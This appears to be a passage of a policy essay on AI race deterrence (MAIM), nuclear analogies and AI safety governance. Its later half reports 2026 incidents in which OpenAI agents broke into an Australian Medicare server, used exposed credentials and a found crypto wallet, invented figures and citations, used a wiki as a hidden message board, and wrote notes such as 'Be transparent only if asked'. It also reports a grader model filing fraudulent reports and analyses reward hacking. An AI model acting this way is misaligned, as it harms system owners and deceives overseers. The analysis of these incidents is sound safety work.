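In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple game to ask whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at every mental task. In the game, each of two states either races or holds back. The numbers rank how good each outcome is for one of the states.

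| Assumptions | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may also be unable to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a state should race whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. In the last row, it gains nothing by racing alone, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct in the strict sense, but the state still cannot do worse by racing, because it gets 3 either way if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Restraint therefore needs some further advantage. They look for it mainly in cooperation, which could bring benefits such as shared safety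 research, and partly in deterrence.

If a threat of sabotage cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 and changed nothing else, a state that expected its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too, but one that expected its rival to race would still race. Even then, each government would need good evidence of what the other is doing.

The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect companies to improve their defences, perhaps by having AI systems find and fix flaws in their software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre it wrongly believed was training the most advanced model. Mazarr, who had warned with his RAND colleagues of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that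 neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives frightened governments smaller steps to take first. They are right that a government might attack without a doctrine. But to defend the doctrine, they need to show that announcing threats would make attacks rarer, and nobody has evidence about that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They also expect any benefit to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips may eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

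In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether it predicts this standoff or recommends it. The answer affects how to judge the replies. If states will sabotage each other's projects anyway, advice on making sabotage less dangerous is valuable even if the resulting balance is unstable. But if states would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, the same advice could make matters worse.

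### The nuclear analogy

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM depends on striking first, so Mazarr says it inverts the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics have applied the wrong test, because sabotage can discourage a project without any retaliation, and even if nobody knows who was responsible. This is a fair reply, but if MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the decades without a nuclear war are not evidence that it would keep the peace.

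Researchers have taken more than deterrence from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use that history to draw lessons for AI, and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project | Secrecy may not buy much time for safety research |
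| International security and strategy | The arms race and mutual deterrence | A race between closely matched rivals is especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | Controls on uranium and other bomb materials | Inspectors may find chips easier to track than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power plants | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

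Critics often dismiss the nuclear analogy because AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies build it, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can help even where the cases differ. It can supply concepts, as deterrence theory did for MAIM, reveal a mistake to avoid, or show why a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve the American lead, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may fail too. The history can also make bold ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work.

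This is a good defence of nuclear history as a source of questions, but a weaker defence of the analogy's overall influence, because Hatz selected works that engaged closely with nuclear history and drew recommendations from it. People who write such works are the most likely to notice where the cases differ, while an official who hears only that MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction may miss the differences.

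### Who is harmed, and what is safe to run

Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence and say it can be a proportionate response to a bid for complete power. Just war ethicists would want more argument, because they usually distinguish pre-emption, which answers an attack that is about to happen, from prevention, which answers a danger that may develop later. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He rejects preventive wars to preserve a balance of power, one of the purposes Hendrycks and Khoja give for sabotage.

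An intelligence recursion might meet Walzer's condition about waiting, but it is less clear that it would show an intention to injure, since the builders might be a company hoping to sell medicines and software. Each step on the ladder also needs a separate judgement. Spoiling a training run may cost only money, while a missile could kill civilian engineers, cleaners and guards. A hospital that used the same data centre might lose its records. Building data centres away from cities would reduce the deaths, but attackers would still need to know what each building was for, as the Minab strike showed.

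Even if every government acts reasonably under pressure, someone still has to order the attack, and the families of the dead could ask that person for reasons. Structural explanations can make these questions easier to overlook because they may make it seem that nobody is to blame.

Safety engineers would instead ask whether either side's system is fit to use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has led AI developers to accept lower safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Even during the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

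MAIM addresses one safety problem, the loss of control over a superintelligence, but its inspectors would mainly check how advanced a project was. Two states could both use unreliable AI in hospitals and weapons without crossing the red line.

Deterrence could either reduce or increase the risk of misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before stronger ones replace them. Deterrence that slowed development would give them more time. But states in a standoff might train their systems to prevail over an adversary, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

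### Governments and scholars in 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have adopted MAIM publicly. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Mazarr, writing around the start of 2026, found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. If these views still hold, neither side feels the fear that MAIM is supposed to rely on.

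Scholars still discuss the idea, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both its supporters and its critics. But some have looked for ways to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up in AI, and prepare their societies for disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Data centres may become targets whatever doctrine governments choose. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier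 AI data centers overseas* warns that they may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree mainly about whether to protect data centres. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them so that nobody can expect to gain from an attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay visible and vulnerable so that nobody can use them to dominate. These policies depend on different forecasts. If AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, an attack may never be worth the risk, and strong defences will reassure both sides. If AI that improves itself could give one state an overwhelming lead within months, the same defences could protect the project its rivals fear most.

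## The AI agent incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government server without anyone telling it to. An agent is a language model that uses software tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. The debate about deterrence assumes that a government would have to order an attack on another country's computers. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 reports of misbehaving agents. As far as anyone knows, none of these incidents injured anyone, so they are more like the false missile warnings than the deaths in Tempe or Minab.

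### How the cases came to light

The disclosures followed a break-in in July. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models reached limited private data and that OpenAI called this its most severe incident of the kind. OpenAI announced the break-in within days.

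Another incident took much longer to become public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers, as a message board. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had kept quiet because the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

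On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, along with six cases. Two involved notes that models wrote to themselves during training. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote, "You do not answer to corporations or governments," and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote, "Be transparent only if asked." In two other cases, agents passed messages or files to one another through channels they were not supposed to use.

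The remaining two incidents involved fabrication. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county. When it still found nothing, it invented the figures. Another agent had worked out an answer correctly, but its instructions asked for a web citation, so it uploaded a file and cited that.

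A later report, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), describes an agent that bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them months later by searching old records. Outsiders were able to find the wiki posts because agents had left them on a public site, but nobody outside OpenAI could have found the notes.

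### The Medicare breach

Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

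OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, spent the following Monday checking whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

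| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations a few days later and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

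OpenAI took too long, but a legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29 days in the middle of the table. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything. To shorten that part, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they ran, which it says it now does for all training and evaluation traffic. The government could have saved several days by giving AI companies a contact on duty around the clock.

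A safety engineer would also ask why an agent in training could reach a foreign government's server. OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. The portal needed basic precautions too, since a human intruder could have used the same flaw.

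### Misaligned or too persistent?

OpenAI classifies all these cases as misalignment. A milder explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its assigned task beyond the limits of its permission. Forlini quotes a description of the agent in the hospital case as "highly persistent". The Medicare agent also seems to fit this explanation, because it was looking for the kind of data its users wanted.

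The two labels overlap. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one pattern of misalignment. It is more useful to ask what the agent was trying to achieve. It may have been trying to help its user and misjudged what was allowed, learned to do whatever earns a high score, or acquired some other aim.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that training rewarded successful cheating, because an automated grader that misses a cheat rewards it like any other correct answer. Suppose an agent that works honestly on a hard question finds the answer 20 per cent of the time, while one that breaks into a database finds it 90 per cent of the time. If the grader catches half the break-ins and gives them nothing, breaking in still earns the reward 45 per cent of the time. The grader would have to catch more than about 78 per cent of break-ins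 before honest work earned more reward. If honest work could never find the answer, the grader would have to catch every break-in to remove the advantage of cheating. A model may therefore learn over-persistence from impossible tasks when the grader misses some of the cheating. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging how the agent got them.

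The models' written reasoning suggests that neither agent simply failed to notice a limit. In the hospital case, the agent repeatedly wrote about whether its actions were ethical, then carried on. In the wallet case, the agent wrote that the funds were "effectively abandoned". But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour, so experiments would provide better evidence.

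Researchers could rerun the Medicare task on a copy of the portal and change one thing at a time. If they added a slow but approved way to get the data, an agent aiming only to finish the task should use it. If they explicitly forbade bypassing access controls, an agent that had wrongly treated the access as permitted should stop. If the agent broke in anyway and hid its method unless a grader would reward honesty, the scoring would be the problem. An agent might recognise the copy as a test and behave unusually well, so researchers should check the results against records of real use.

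The notes are harder to explain as eagerness to help. Hiding mistakes might improve the model's score, but it does nothing for the user. The Astra notes do not obviously help the user or improve the score. They resemble the "jailbreak" prompts that people post online to get chatbots to break their rules, so the model may have reproduced a familiar kind of text. OpenAI could judge how much the notes matter by comparing what the model did after reading one with what it did on the same task without one.

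If agents misjudge what they are allowed to do, developers can state limits more clearly and reward agents for reporting that they cannot finish a task. If agents have learned to maximize scores, clearer instructions will do little until developers improve the graders. If agents have other aims, better graders may only teach them to hide those aims, so developers should restrict what the agents can access and may have to delay release. Cutting off internet access works in all three cases, but only during training and testing, because customers need agents to use the web for tasks such as booking flights.

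### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can see warnings for years and stop treating them as warnings. The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for hot gas eroding their rubber seals, called O-rings, but engineers found such erosion after several flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, so engineers and managers came to regard some erosion as an acceptable risk. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching Challenger the next morning in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

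Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The people who approved the launch followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe, because years of small decisions had changed what they counted as safe. They did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. Hardly anyone had broken a rule, so punishing rule-breakers would not have helped much.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They compare them with NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, and describe four mechanisms:

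| Mechanism | Historical example | Claimed parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A late launch schedule left NASA's engineers having to prove that a flight was unsafe | Competition makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles with eroded seals kept returning | Companies treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled odd readings informally, so managers did not hear of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who approve a release |
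| Weakening oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

Parts of the last column are well documented. Companies write their own policies, and several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products came first. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. But the reassignment does not show that the work is now done worse. Barkett and colleagues infer that staff have seen warning signs and come to accept them, which is the crucial step, and they admit that the evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

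The Medicare breach does not fit Vaughan's account well. NASA's engineers had examined the eroded seals and written about them, whereas OpenAI first failed by not checking what its agent was doing, and apparently did not know for weeks that it had entered the portal. The wiki episode fits better, because OpenAI's staff knew about it and the company treated its similarity to earlier incidents as a reason not to publish. The fit is still imperfect, because a company can decide that an incident is not news without deciding that it is harmless.

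Unlike NASA, OpenAI reportedly paused work while it added safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, relays a report that the company stopped Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. This counts against the idea that OpenAI had come to see such behaviour as normal. But it had just suffered a very public break-in, whereas Vaughan's theory is about how organisations respond to small signs that outsiders never see.

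One such sign was the invented web citation, whose earliest example dates from October 2025. OpenAI's records could show when staff first noticed it, what they wrote about it, and whether they judged later examples more leniently. Barkett and colleagues suggest that outsiders read successive versions of companies' safety policies. A company is probably learning if its changes follow new safety findings, and probably drifting if its rules loosen whenever a competitor releases a model. This test would give stronger evidence than the three disasters, which cannot show how often organisations drift without a disaster.

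### An intrusion that nobody ordered

OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had taken patients' records or personal information, and Albanese said the same "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If that is right, the breach wronged the Australian public more by intruding on a system they rely on than by exposing private information. It is still fair to ask who would have owed patients an explanation if their records had been there.

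Simpson and Müller hold a general who sends out a half-competent robot responsible, even though the general did not choose its victims. Similarly, no one at OpenAI chose the portal as a target, but the company ran an agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach the internet, so there is no need to posit a responsibility gap. The Australian government would also owe patients an explanation for the flaw in its server.

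Headlines about agents "going rogue" can obscure this. Singhal describes how blaming the machine protects the people behind it, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. Some of OpenAI's statements avoid putting all the blame on the machine. Kai Chen, who leads research on the company's alignment team, told Axios that OpenAI had lacked sufficient security controls and had been surprised by how fast its models improved.

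A strategist would worry that if Australian analysts had found the test file in June, they would have seen a foreign intruder exploring a government server and could not have told whether it was a spy, a criminal or a research project. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for what a private company does only if the state directed or controlled the act, or later adopted it as its own. Nothing suggests that the US government did any of these things. Governments disagree about how far a state must go to stop companies on its territory from harming other countries' computers.

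Australia, as an American ally, could simply complain to Altman. If the same agent had entered a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing would have had to rely on an American company's assurance that nobody ordered it. In the standoff that supporters of MAIM describe, covert sabotage is the first step of escalation, so the intrusion could easily look like the start of an attack. A state could also disguise a real attack as a runaway agent. Because an explanation that arrives after 83 days is much less convincing, a sensible policy would treat an intrusion as an accident only if the company reports it promptly and hands over the agent's complete logs.

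### Reporting compared with aviation

Barkett and colleagues recommend copying two American institutions. One is the NTSB, which investigated the crash in Tempe. The other is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots, controllers and others who want to report a hazard or their own mistake.

| | NTSB | ASRS | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The aircraft's operator, by law | Anyone involved, voluntarily | Any employee may flag a case, and the company decides |
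| To whom | An independent investigator | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | OpenAI's own safety teams, then the public |
| How soon | Immediately after an accident or listed serious incident | Within ten days, to gain protection from most penalties for honest mistakes | Six or 12 business days for simpler cases, longer for complex ones |
| What the public sees | The investigators' findings | Reports without names | OpenAI's account |

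Under OpenAI's framework, the longer track is mainly for complex cases that involve outsiders. Some delay is reasonable, since announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites other intruders. But the people with the most at stake, such as the Australian government, get the least certain deadline. Private notice to the victim could have a short fixed deadline even when publication has to wait.

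An incident's similarity to an earlier one is also a poor reason not to report it. An airline must still report an engine fire even if it had one last month. The second fire may be more informative than the first, because it suggests that the first was not a fluke and begins to show how often such fires happen.

Existing AI rules leave gaps. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A California law covers models that deceive their developers outside testing, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, so it probably would not cover an agent that reads a statistics portal's settings.

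Investigators also need the equivalent of a flight recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach eight weeks later because it had kept such records. However, OpenAI examined those records itself, whereas after a plane crash someone other than the airline examines the recorder.

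### What a cheating rate tells a buyer

Counts of published incidents are weak evidence of which company's agents are safest. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside register, lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, publishes with its models. Anthropic's share may be high only because it publishes more detail. OpenAI's 19 cases come from billions of runs, but nobody knows how many others its reviewers missed.

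Standard tests avoid this problem because every model faces the same tasks. Suppose a tester runs two agents through the same 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs and the other in 50 per cent. A buyer would have good reason to prefer the first.

Even at the lower rate of 0.8 per cent, a business that gave the first agent 100 jobs would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one cheat (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), if the chance were the same on every job. But the chance probably varies between jobs. An agent that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 per cent, if each scenario had the same number of runs. A business whose work resembled that one scenario could expect cheating in about one job in five.

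The rate also does not measure how much harm each cheat would do. An agent that makes up a citation in one of every 100 jobs may be a nuisance, while one that breaks into a government server in one of every 10,000 jobs could cause a diplomatic crisis. Services Australia would learn more from testing how often an agent keeps trying to enter an outside system after being refused access.
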